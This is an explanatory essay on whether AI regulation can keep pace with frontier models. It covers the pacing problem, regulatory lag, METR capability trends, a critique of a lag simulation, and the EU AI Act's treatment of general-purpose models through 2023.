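# Can regulators keep pace with frontier AI? Executive orders, the EU AI Act and the lag between capability and rules

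## What it means for rules to keep pace

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments have been trying to write rules for AI since 2021, when the European Commission proposed a comprehensive law, the AI Act. In the United States, presidents have issued executive orders, states have passed laws and members of Congress have introduced bills.

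Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 fewer than 100 days after GPT-5, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). Few legislatures can pass a serious bill in that time.

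What counts as "frontier" also changes. A model that is frontier AI one year is ordinary the next, so unless someone amends it, a rule that names a fixed level of capability will eventually cover models its drafters never had in mind.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to change faster than the law that governs it. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem*, 2018). The legal scholar Gary Marchant treated the problem more fully in 2011, with robotics and biotechnology among his examples. He argued that innovation speeds up while law, if anything, slows down, because legislatures deadlock, agencies' procedures become more rigid and courts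 take years to decide a case. As a result, some technologies end up under outdated rules and others under no rules at all.

Downes's sentence is more a slogan than a measurement, since nobody has a common unit for the growth of a technology and the growth of a body of law. The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield rejects its premise. He argues that law is itself a social technology for regulating behaviour as conditions change, and that it can keep up. Some of what looks like slowness is lawyers and judges waiting for a technology to mature because they think an early law will be a mistake. But Fairfield expects the gap between society and its tools to widen unless the overhaul of law begins now.

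Rules can keep pace with AI if regulation speeds up or if AI development or deployment slows down. Tekla Emborg draws this distinction in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), an article about the AI Act, and notes that slowing the technology meets much more political and industrial opposition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) nevertheless examines what slowing development might involve. It compares several rules for pacing a frontier lab, one of which would make the lab do its capability research with an older model, nine months old in one example.

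### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a government that could legislate overnight would face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

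The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology's effects tend to be hard to predict early and why the technology tends to be hard to control later. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only after companies have sold it at scale in their products and people and institutions have changed their habits around it. By then, some groups have a stake in keeping the technology as it is, and they resist change. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

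The bind is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that, over some forty years, industrial democracies did remarkably well at limiting environmental and safety risks, including those of new technologies. New technologies often caused harm in familiar ways that regulators could already limit. A novel engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. Nuclear power and civil aviation posed unfamiliar risks, but control worked because competent organisations ran a fairly small number of facilities or highly standardised designs, with several layers of safety and close monitoring.

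The same article also lists the kinds of risk that societies handle badly, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". A general-purpose model is close to a textbook example. But as with nuclear power, only a handful of companies build at the frontier. This helps regulators who know what to ask for identify which companies to ask, at least until anyone can download a comparable model for free.

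### Where the time goes

Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a new capability or risk and the enforcement of a rule on it. It consists of four successive delays. First, somebody has to notice the risk. Then a legislature or agency has to decide on a rule. The rule then has to start to apply, often years after its adoption, because companies need time to comply and regulators need staff and technical standards. Finally, an authority has to enforce it. Each delay has its own causes, and a government can shorten one without shortening the others.

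American railways show how uneven the four can be. Positive train control automatically stops a train when a collision is imminent. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, saw the need early. NTSB (2021) dates the first preventable crash it investigated to 1969 and says the agency called for the technology for more than 50 years. Deciding took until 2008, when a collision at Chatsworth, California, pushed Congress to pass a law, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. Application took another twelve years. The law set a deadline of December 2015, the railroads said they might not meet it, and Congress moved it to 2018, with up to two more years for some companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. The railroads complied by the last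 day of 2020. Between 1969 and 2019, the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented.

A British government inquiry reported in 1930 that 66% of the asbestos workers it examined with 20 or more years in the trade had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Dust regulations followed in 1931 but, according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*, were largely unenforced until 1969. Researchers disagree about how long it took to recognise the risk. Gee and Greenberg count from a factory inspector's warning in 1898. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, argues that the early warnings were a few lines in very long reports, that no compelling evidence existed before the late 1920s, and that only hindsight makes the delay look like neglect. Anyone who measures regulatory lag faces the same problem, because the lag starts when a risk becomes known and people disagree, usually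 afterwards, about when that was.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI in robots and other machines, divides the delay differently, into an observational lag, an institutional lag and a distributive lag, which is the time it takes to adjust to shifts in who gains and who loses. The observational lag corresponds roughly to noticing. But a single institutional lag is too coarse for the history of AI rules, because a legislature can adopt a law and then postpone it, or the law can apply but go unenforced.

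### The instruments

How long each delay lasts depends a good deal on the legal instrument. Seven of them recur in the regulation of frontier AI.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Does it bind companies? | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature: Congress, a US state legislature, or the European Parliament and Council on a Commission proposal | Yes | A later statute, an expiry date in the text, or a court ruling |
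| Executive order | The US president | Not directly; it instructs federal agencies, which need legal powers of their own to bind companies | A later order, a statute or a court ruling |
| Notice-and-comment rule | A US agency, after publishing a draft and taking public comments | Yes | A new rulemaking, an act of Congress or a court ruling |
| Interim final rule | A US agency, which issues the rule in final form before the public has commented | Yes | A further rule, an act of Congress or a court ruling, for instance that the agency had no good reason to skip prior comment |
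| Delegated act | The European Commission, within limits that an EU law sets, unless Parliament or Council objects | Yes, where it changes duties that bind them | A further delegated act, a new EU law or a ruling of the EU's courts |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No, but a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers | Revision or withdrawal by the standards bodies, or removal of the EU's official recognition |
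| Code of practice | Under the AI Act, independent experts, with developers and other parties taking part and the AI Office organising the work | No; developers sign it to show that they comply with the Act | Revision; a company can also withdraw its signature |

Rules that can be made quickly are usually easier to undo. A president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, and the next president can revoke it just as fast, while a statute needs majorities to pass or repeal. Whether a rule is binding is separate from its speed and durability. A harmonised standard is not binding, but companies may be unable to prepare for a binding law until the standard exists.

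The delegated act is a compromise in which the legislature settles the essentials and lets the Commission amend specified parts later without a full legislative procedure. Emborg recommended wide use of it in the AI Act for this reason, but acknowledged its drawbacks. Elected institutions no longer have to approve each change, although either can block one, and companies face some uncertainty about what the law will cover next year.

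### Three senses of keeping pace

People often mean different things when they argue about whether regulators can keep pace with AI. One meaning is that a rule exists before the harm occurs. The British asbestos regulations fail this test even on Bartrip's generous account, because workers had died of asbestosis before anyone drafted the rules.

Keeping pace can also mean having a rule that still fits the technology. The asbestos rules did poorly here too. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the riskier work of people who used the material, and Britain's new dust limit of 1969 took no account of the cancers that asbestos causes. A rule can also come early and still not fit. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act came out before ChatGPT existed, and Emborg points out that it contained no definition of general-purpose AI.

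The remaining sense of keeping pace is being able to respond when something happens, by finding out what a model did and ordering a fix or taking the model off the market. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) treat the choice between preventing harms and responding to them as one of seven factors in designing AI policy, and warn that these factors often conflict. Response depends less on detailed rules than on legal powers, information and people who understand the technology. It does not necessarily require new law, since victims can already sue for negligence or breach of contract. But Bengio and colleagues doubt that this is currently enough, because an AI harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread among developers, application builders and users.

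A regulator can keep pace in one sense but not in another. Detailed rules adopted early are the most likely to stop fitting the technology. Vague rules fit for longer, but they give companies less guidance and leave more to enforcers. Each episode in the following sections is judged in all three senses.

### The case for waiting

Some lag may be worth having. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that doing nothing may sometimes be the best option. Their main reason is that statutes are "sticky". Once a law passes, companies reorganise around it, and a compliance industry develops with an interest in keeping it, whether or not it is well drafted. The law then becomes hard to change, as a technology does in Collingridge's late stage. One jurisdiction's mistake can also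 affect others. A California flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and spread the use of flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms became clear only later.

Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI harms to the common law, which judges develop case by case. A court can decide whether a chatbot's maker was negligent without first writing a definition of "chatbot" that has to last twenty years, and litigation brings out facts about failures that no legislature could have anticipated. If lawmakers must legislate, they want sunset clauses, which make a statute expire unless it is renewed; sunrise clauses, which delay a statute until the regulator has the capacity to apply it; and compulsory reviews of whether the law worked. They do not expect lawmakers to adopt these measures, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

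This is a good argument about harms that are limited in size and that money can repair, but it is much weaker where the harm cannot be undone. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure, and Gee and Greenberg report that a few months of exposure can be enough. A regulator who waited for deaths to prove the danger would have allowed decades of further exposure, and no later rule could have removed the fibres from anyone's lungs. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attaches the same condition to its own examples of success. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards, which counts as a success only if the environment does not collapse in the meantime.

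A lawsuit would do little to remedy some of the harms feared from frontier AI, such as a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Dickinson and Frazier accept targeted, temporary statutes for truly novel, systemic risks. There is still disagreement about which AI risks fit that description, and how much evidence a government should want before it acts as if one does.

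Collingridge did not conclude that governments should either rush or wait. Genus and Stirling stress that he wanted decisions about technology to be correctable and future options to stay open, so that a society could find its mistakes and still be able to reverse them. A sunset clause does something like this for a statute. For the technology itself, his advice pointed towards many small units rather than dependence on a few very large ones with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has developed the other way. Bengio and colleagues find that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them at once.

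## How long rules take and how fast models change

In 2008 US agencies had little systematic data on how long their rules took to make, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, used case studies. Its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) covers 16 significant rules that agencies issued between January 2006 and May 2008. They took just over four years on average, from the first work to publication of the final text. The quickest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on online forums for shareholders, took eight months. The slowest, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on the drug labelling that doctors consult, took nearly fourteen years.

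That rule and another FDA rule, on dietary supplements, raise the average considerably. The other fourteen averaged a little over three years. Averages also varied by agency: just over a year for the SEC's four rules, just over three years for the Department of Transportation's, and five and a half years for the Environmental Protection Agency's.

Across the 16 rules, about three-fifths of the total time passed before the agency published a draft for comment. The true share is probably higher, because officials said that staff sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official start. Nobody knows exactly when a rule begins, so GAO used the agencies' best estimates.

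Rules take longer when their subject is complicated or when they need review by the White House budget office and other agencies. Management can also set a rule aside for more urgent work, while a deadline from Congress or a court may speed it up. But a rule's size and complexity explained less about how long it took than one might expect, since some minor rules took as long as major ones.

Sixteen rules, two from each of eight offices, are a small sample for an average, and GAO says they are not representative. The rules are also nearly twenty years old. GAO sampled only finished rules, leaving out any that an agency started and then abandoned, which makes the process look faster than it is.

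### Brussels and Beijing

EU laws usually go through the ordinary legislative procedure, which typically takes one to two years when Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree at first reading. The AI Act took about 39 months, from the Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021 to its entry into force on 1 August 2024. The 16 rules GAO studied took about 20 months on average over the comparable stretch, from published draft to final text.

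China was much faster with its interim measures on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 11 April 2023, and the final measures took effect 126 days later, on 15 August. That was eight and a half months after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates China's speed advantage. The measures were administrative rules, so no parliament had to pass them, and officials could build on existing rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. They also covered only one kind of service, whereas the AI Act covers uses of AI ranging from toys to border control. Still, a government can regulate a new kind of AI in months if it already has the legal powers and few people can block it.

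### How often a new model appears

The simplest measure of how fast models change is the time between one flagship model and the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's essay from 2026. OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 almost as quickly.

A longer record, kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, shows a similar pace. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 entered its public log, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in August 2025. By August 2026 the log also listed GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, some of them in coding versions, and Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. That is, on average, a new OpenAI model at least every two and a half months and a new Opus at least every four.

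The interval between releases is hard to interpret because companies choose their own version numbers, and a step from 5.3 to 5.4 may be large or small. The interval also doesn't account for models that a laboratory uses internally before releasing them.

Even evaluators struggle to keep up with new models. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and the same version of its page had no results for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. A regulator that wanted independent test results before acting would already be behind when it began to act on each new model.

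### How long a task a model can finish

METR tries to measure what new models can do by giving them software, machine-learning and security tasks, most of which skilled people have also attempted. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long a task takes a person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone. The model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, but it can't do everything a person can do in two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human comparison is with somebody new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, rather than an employee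 who knows the code.

The headline result is the doubling time, and METR has published several:

- 196 days, for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.
- 131 days, for models released since 2023. The confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days.
- 89 days, for models released since 2024.

These estimates all come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. They use the same method, so changing the starting year alone more than halves the estimated doubling time. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older set of 170 tasks and 131 days on its newer set of 228.

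On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That is faster than one well-informed forecaster expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an earlier median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

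### What the doubling time leaves out

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks, since in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimates for the rest.

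Doublings of a model's time horizon also represent unequal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Above that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

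The more serious problem is that METR's main tasks have answers a computer can check. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but badly where success is hard to define or slow to appear. For the November update, METR added tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

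*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while the companies' figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

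A gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to dismiss, but part of it may come from how the comparison was made. The 26.7-hour figure is an estimate from a general index of benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. Critics have also told Naam that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible for anyone, which would lower a time horizon based on 80% success. Even so, METR's chart describes tidy tasks, so legislators should not read it as a forecast of what AI will do in an ordinary office.

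### Compute and efficiency

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, cites a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues for the figure that training compute doubles about every six months, which is a fourfold increase a year.

A model's capability depends on compute and on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from each operation. With a better training method, the same computers produce a stronger model, so capability can rise while compute stays the same. Users can also get more from a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work. Growth in compute doesn't include either gain, so it is best read as a measure of how much computation developers put into training runs, and is a poor guide to how capable the resulting models are.

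### The AI Act, measured in model generations

Dividing the time a law took by these intervals gives a rough idea of how far the technology moved in the meantime. The AI Act's timeline has three obvious end points. The Act entered into force about 39 months after it was proposed. The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, 79 months after the proposal.

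| Clock | One step | Steps in 39 months | Steps in 63 months | Steps in 79 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship releases, fast | 2.5 months | 16 | 25 | 32 |
| Flagship releases, slower | 4 months | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Task length, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Task length, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Task length, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 13 | 22 | 27 |
| Task length, November 2026 figure | 3.6 months | 11 | 18 | 22 |
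| Training compute | 6 months | 7 | 11 | 13 |

Between 10 and 25 steps had passed by the time the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Where the steps are doublings in task length, 10 of them multiply it by about a thousand and 22 by about four million.

Some of the table's entries are historically wrong because they apply recent figures to earlier years. The 89-day rate describes models since 2024 and is not evidence of the rate in 2021. The release intervals are from 2025 and 2026, and laboratories released flagship models less often when the Commission was drafting.

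One check is to start from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of three and a half minutes on METR's newer task set. If the best models of November 2026 manage about 40 hours, the horizon grew almost 700-fold in 44 months, doubling every 4.7 months. Applying that rate from March 2023, and the slower rate of one doubling every 196 days before then, gives about 12 doublings between the proposal and August 2026, or roughly a 4,000-fold increase. The figure is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but each rate is applied only to the years it describes.

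The starting point matters almost as much. If the lag on general-purpose models begins with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, enforcement came after 44 months instead of 63, and every figure in that column falls by nearly a third. The last column ends a year in the future, so its figures depend on today's pace continuing until then.

These counts don't measure how badly a rule fits. For example, a duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense after 25 releases as after one.

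### A simulation of the lag

In a January 2026 paper, Kim uses a simulation based on the AI Act to compare two ways of reducing delay. In the simulation, legislating a year earlier reduces the "social burden" of unregulated AI by 64.2%, while shortening the rollout by a year reduces it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that governments should act early, with guidelines if necessary, rather than wait for a flawless law.

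The model has two S-shaped curves, each rising from 0 to 1. The first represents the spread of the technology and reaches its halfway point one year after ChatGPT's launch. Its steepness comes from the six-month doubling of compute. The second represents how much of the technology institutions cover, and reaches 10% after a lag L and 90% after a further rollout period D. Kim sets L at 1.67 years, the time from ChatGPT's launch to the Act's entry into force, and D at two years. The social burden is the area between the curves while the technology curve is higher.

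Nearly all of the result follows from Kim's placing the halfway point of the second curve at L + D/2. Cutting a year from L moves that point a full year earlier, while cutting a year from D moves it only half a year. This two-to-one ratio follows from how the formula defines L and D, although Kim presents it as a finding about sensitivity.

The percentages also follow from the curves' halfway points. The total area between two curves of this kind equals the distance between those points. Sliding a curve to the right adds an area equal to the distance it moves, and changing its steepness adds as much area on one side of the halfway point as it removes on the other. Kim's halfway points are at 1 year and 2.67 years, so the area is 1.67. Moving the second curve a year earlier removes 1/1.67 of that area, or 60%, and moving it half a year earlier removes 30%.

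The simulation's figures differ slightly because it starts counting at ChatGPT's launch and ignores periods in which institutions are ahead. The main result depends little on how fast AI improves. If the doubling time is twelve months instead of six, the same calculation gives about 60% for the earlier law and 22% for the shorter rollout.

A different assumption about rollout would remove the contrast. In Kim's curve, a law has partial effect throughout the rollout and reaches half coverage midway. But a duty that applies from a fixed date may do little before then. If coverage instead jumped from nothing to full at the end of the rollout, cutting a year from either the lag or the rollout would have the same effect, a reduction of about 38%. The AI Act probably falls between these cases, because companies prepare in advance and some duties apply earlier than others.

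Kim's advice also does not match the data. Kim describes the timing strategy as starting legislative discussions earlier, but the lag in the simulation ends when the law enters into force, and the Commission had started work on the AI Act well before ChatGPT. The 64% figure is for finishing a year sooner, which could mean less negotiation or less scrutiny. The model would not capture any resulting decline in the quality of the law, because it measures how much institutions cover, not whether their rules work.

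Kim says that the percentages illustrate a structure and are not predictions. Read that way, the paper sensibly argues that time lost before a law exists counts in full, while a gradual rollout gives some protection along the way. It does not show that passing a law faster is twice as good as enforcing it faster.

### Whether capability is the right clock

Kim's simulation also assumes that growth in AI's capability turns fully and immediately into effects on society. The paper includes a coefficient for friction but sets it to 1, which means no friction. A serious counterargument is that friction largely determines how AI affects society.

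Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this determines how quickly AI affects society. One of their examples is drug development, where AI may well find candidate drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but didn't change society as soon as the technology worked.

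If they are right, the table above measures the wrong intervals. A hospital does not adopt a new diagnostic system every two and a half months, because it has to buy the software, connect it to patient records, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Hospital regulators would then have years to watch and respond, however many models OpenAI released in the meantime.

Kapoor and colleagues still think that institutions need serious reform and that society's resilience to AI's harms is the most neglected defence. They also criticise people who treat slowing change as a goal in itself.

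The argument holds best for harms that depend on an organisation adopting AI, such as unfair hiring, wrong credit decisions, medical errors and job losses in a large firm. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover most of these harms, so the 79-month delay is less alarming for them than the count of 32 model releases makes it seem. But slow adoption helps only if most of it is still to come. Employers were already using software to sort applicants when the Commission wrote its draft, so a rule that applies from December 2027 will be too late for the people that software has already rejected.

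For consumer products, the time between model releases is a reasonable measure of how quickly regulators need to respond. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, without waiting for a procurement department, and ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. If a new version gives dangerous advice to teenagers, the harm can spread as fast as the company updates its app.

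Deliberate misuse hardly depends on wide adoption. One group with a capable model could attack a power grid or try to make a biological weapon while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy licences. Slow adoption may even make things worse, because defenders are often slow adopters themselves. A water company that takes two years to replace its software faces attackers who can switch to a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is partly why they emphasise resilience so strongly.

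The other exception is inside the AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding: capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts it less than a year away.

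The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Kapoor and colleagues are also sceptical that current systems can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. Both findings could hold if AI speeds up coding and experiments while people still choose what to study. Either way, this risk can arrive before hospitals and banks reorganise, because a laboratory is the fastest adopter of its own models and can use a new one before releasing it to anyone. If development really has doubled in speed, models now advance about twice as far during each month spent negotiating a rule on frontier development as they did in 2025.

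## How the EU's draft met general-purpose models, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It had published a policy paper in February 2020, which received 1,215 responses, and had rewritten its first impact assessment after its own review board objected. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the proposal nineteen months before ChatGPT launched, called the framework "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices".

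### A product-safety law for software

The Commission modelled the proposal on EU law for products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Before selling a toy, its maker has to establish that it meets the legal requirements and put a CE mark on it. The maker may then sell the toy anywhere in the EU, while national authorities watch the market for unsafe products. Few people wanted to put every piece of AI software through this, so the Commission sorted AI systems into tiers and required the full procedure for only one.

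- Prohibited practices. The draft banned four, including social scoring by public authorities and subliminal manipulation likely to harm people. Negotiators later doubled the list to eight.
- High-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that already need an outside inspection, such as certain medical devices. Others serve sensitive uses that the law lists, in eight areas including employment, education and policing.
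- Systems with transparency duties. People have to know when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to disclose that it is artificial.
- Everything else. A spam filter carries no new duties, though its maker may follow a voluntary code of conduct.

A system's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use intended by its provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Authorities determine this purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Two companies selling nearly identical text-sorting software could therefore face very different duties if one advertises it for spam and the other for job applications.

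Under the draft, the Commission could also add a new use to the high-risk list by delegated act if its risk was at least as great as that of those already listed. But the new use had to fall within the eight existing areas, and only the legislature could add a ninth.

### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Under the 2021 proposal, the company would have had to go through roughly these steps:

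1. It confirms the tier. The company markets the tool for recruitment, recruitment is on the list, and so the tool is high-risk.
2. It looks for ways the tool could do harm, such as ranking women lower for engineering jobs, and reduces those risks. It has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and to keep doing so for as long as the tool is in service.
3. It checks its data, which must be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. They also have to suit the people and places the tool is for. CVs from Danish graduates would be a poor basis for ranking warehouse workers in Greece.
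4. It builds in logs and a way for a recruiter to oversee the tool, tests the tool against accuracy thresholds that it set beforehand, and writes the documentation and instructions.
5. It carries out the conformity assessment, which is the check that the tool meets all these requirements. If the tool passes, the company attaches the CE mark and registers it in a public EU database.
6. After the sale, it monitors how the tool performs and reports serious incidents to the authorities. If it changes the tool substantially or gives it a new purpose, it has to repeat the assessment.

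Under the draft, companies would do the conformity assessment themselves for every listed use except remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, which needed an outside assessor. The European Commission argued that the field was too new for there to be enough qualified auditors, and relied on authorities to catch bad assessments afterwards. The company with the most to gain from a sale would therefore be the first to decide whether the product was fit to sell. Ordinary product law also allows self-assessment for many goods, but it is easier to accept for a toy, whose sharp edges an inspector can feel, than for a ranking system whose bias shows only across thousands of applicants.

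### A model without a purpose

Almost every step above depends on knowing what the system is for. A general-purpose model can rank CVs, but it can also write code, translate letters and explain a tax form. Nobody can say whether its training data represent the people it will affect, because it could affect anyone. There is also no obvious accuracy threshold to test it against, since an error rate that is harmless in a poem may be unacceptable in a medical summary.

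The draft could treat a general-purpose model in two ways, both bad. If the developer declared no high-risk purpose, it had almost no obligations, and the full burden of compliance fell on any company that later built a CV-screening tool on the model. That company might be a start-up with ten employees and no access to the training data. If the developer was instead responsible for every possible use, it would have to assess the model for policing, exams, loans and border control before releasing it.

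The problem could have been seen before ChatGPT. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose language model, to outside developers in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Member states soon noticed the gap. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a partial redraft by the Slovenian presidency, added an article in November 2021 that exempted general-purpose systems. Under the redraft, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose, so selling one triggered no duties. Anyone who gave it a purpose, or built it into a regulated product, became the provider, with the provider's duties. Developers of the underlying system were only to cooperate "as appropriate".

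France took over the presidency in January 2022 and took the opposite approach. Member states discussed its text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency then produced the final version. The member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's launch, and ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after.

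That version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), applied some of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose. In those requirements, "intended purpose" now meant possible use. The ministers left the Commission to decide how the requirements should apply to such systems. It would do so within 18 months of the law's entry into force, through an implementing act, a Commission measure that a committee of member states votes on.

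A developer could avoid these requirements by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not apply if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Even so, it would have been an attractive option for a company whose lawyers could write the exclusion into its terms of service.

The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It wanted a full impact assessment first, and warned that Europe might lose access to general-purpose systems in high-risk areas. It was right about the logic, because the Commission had justified the whole proposal by saying that risk comes from particular uses, and the Council was now regulating systems based on how they might be used.

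### From ChatGPT to the December deal

The European Parliament hadn't settled its position when ChatGPT appeared. It had planned a committee vote for early 2023, but the committees didn't vote until May. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28. By then, members had watched constituents use the technology for months.

Parliament wrote rules for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The Council had started from high-risk uses, but Parliament put duties on the model itself, which applied before anyone built it into a product. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data and register their models. Parliament put these duties directly in the law, so they didn't depend on a later Commission measure.

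In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They proposed that developers follow compulsory codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and that the law regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. They had a reasonable argument, although France and Germany also each had a young developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The science of testing models was immature, a rushed statute could write bad tests into law, and fixed compliance costs weigh more on a start-up than on Google.

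Their position was weakest on dangers that don't depend on a particular application. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, rules on recruitment software or credit scoring won't address that danger. Companies that build products on the model can't remove the ability, and only the developer can test for it before release.

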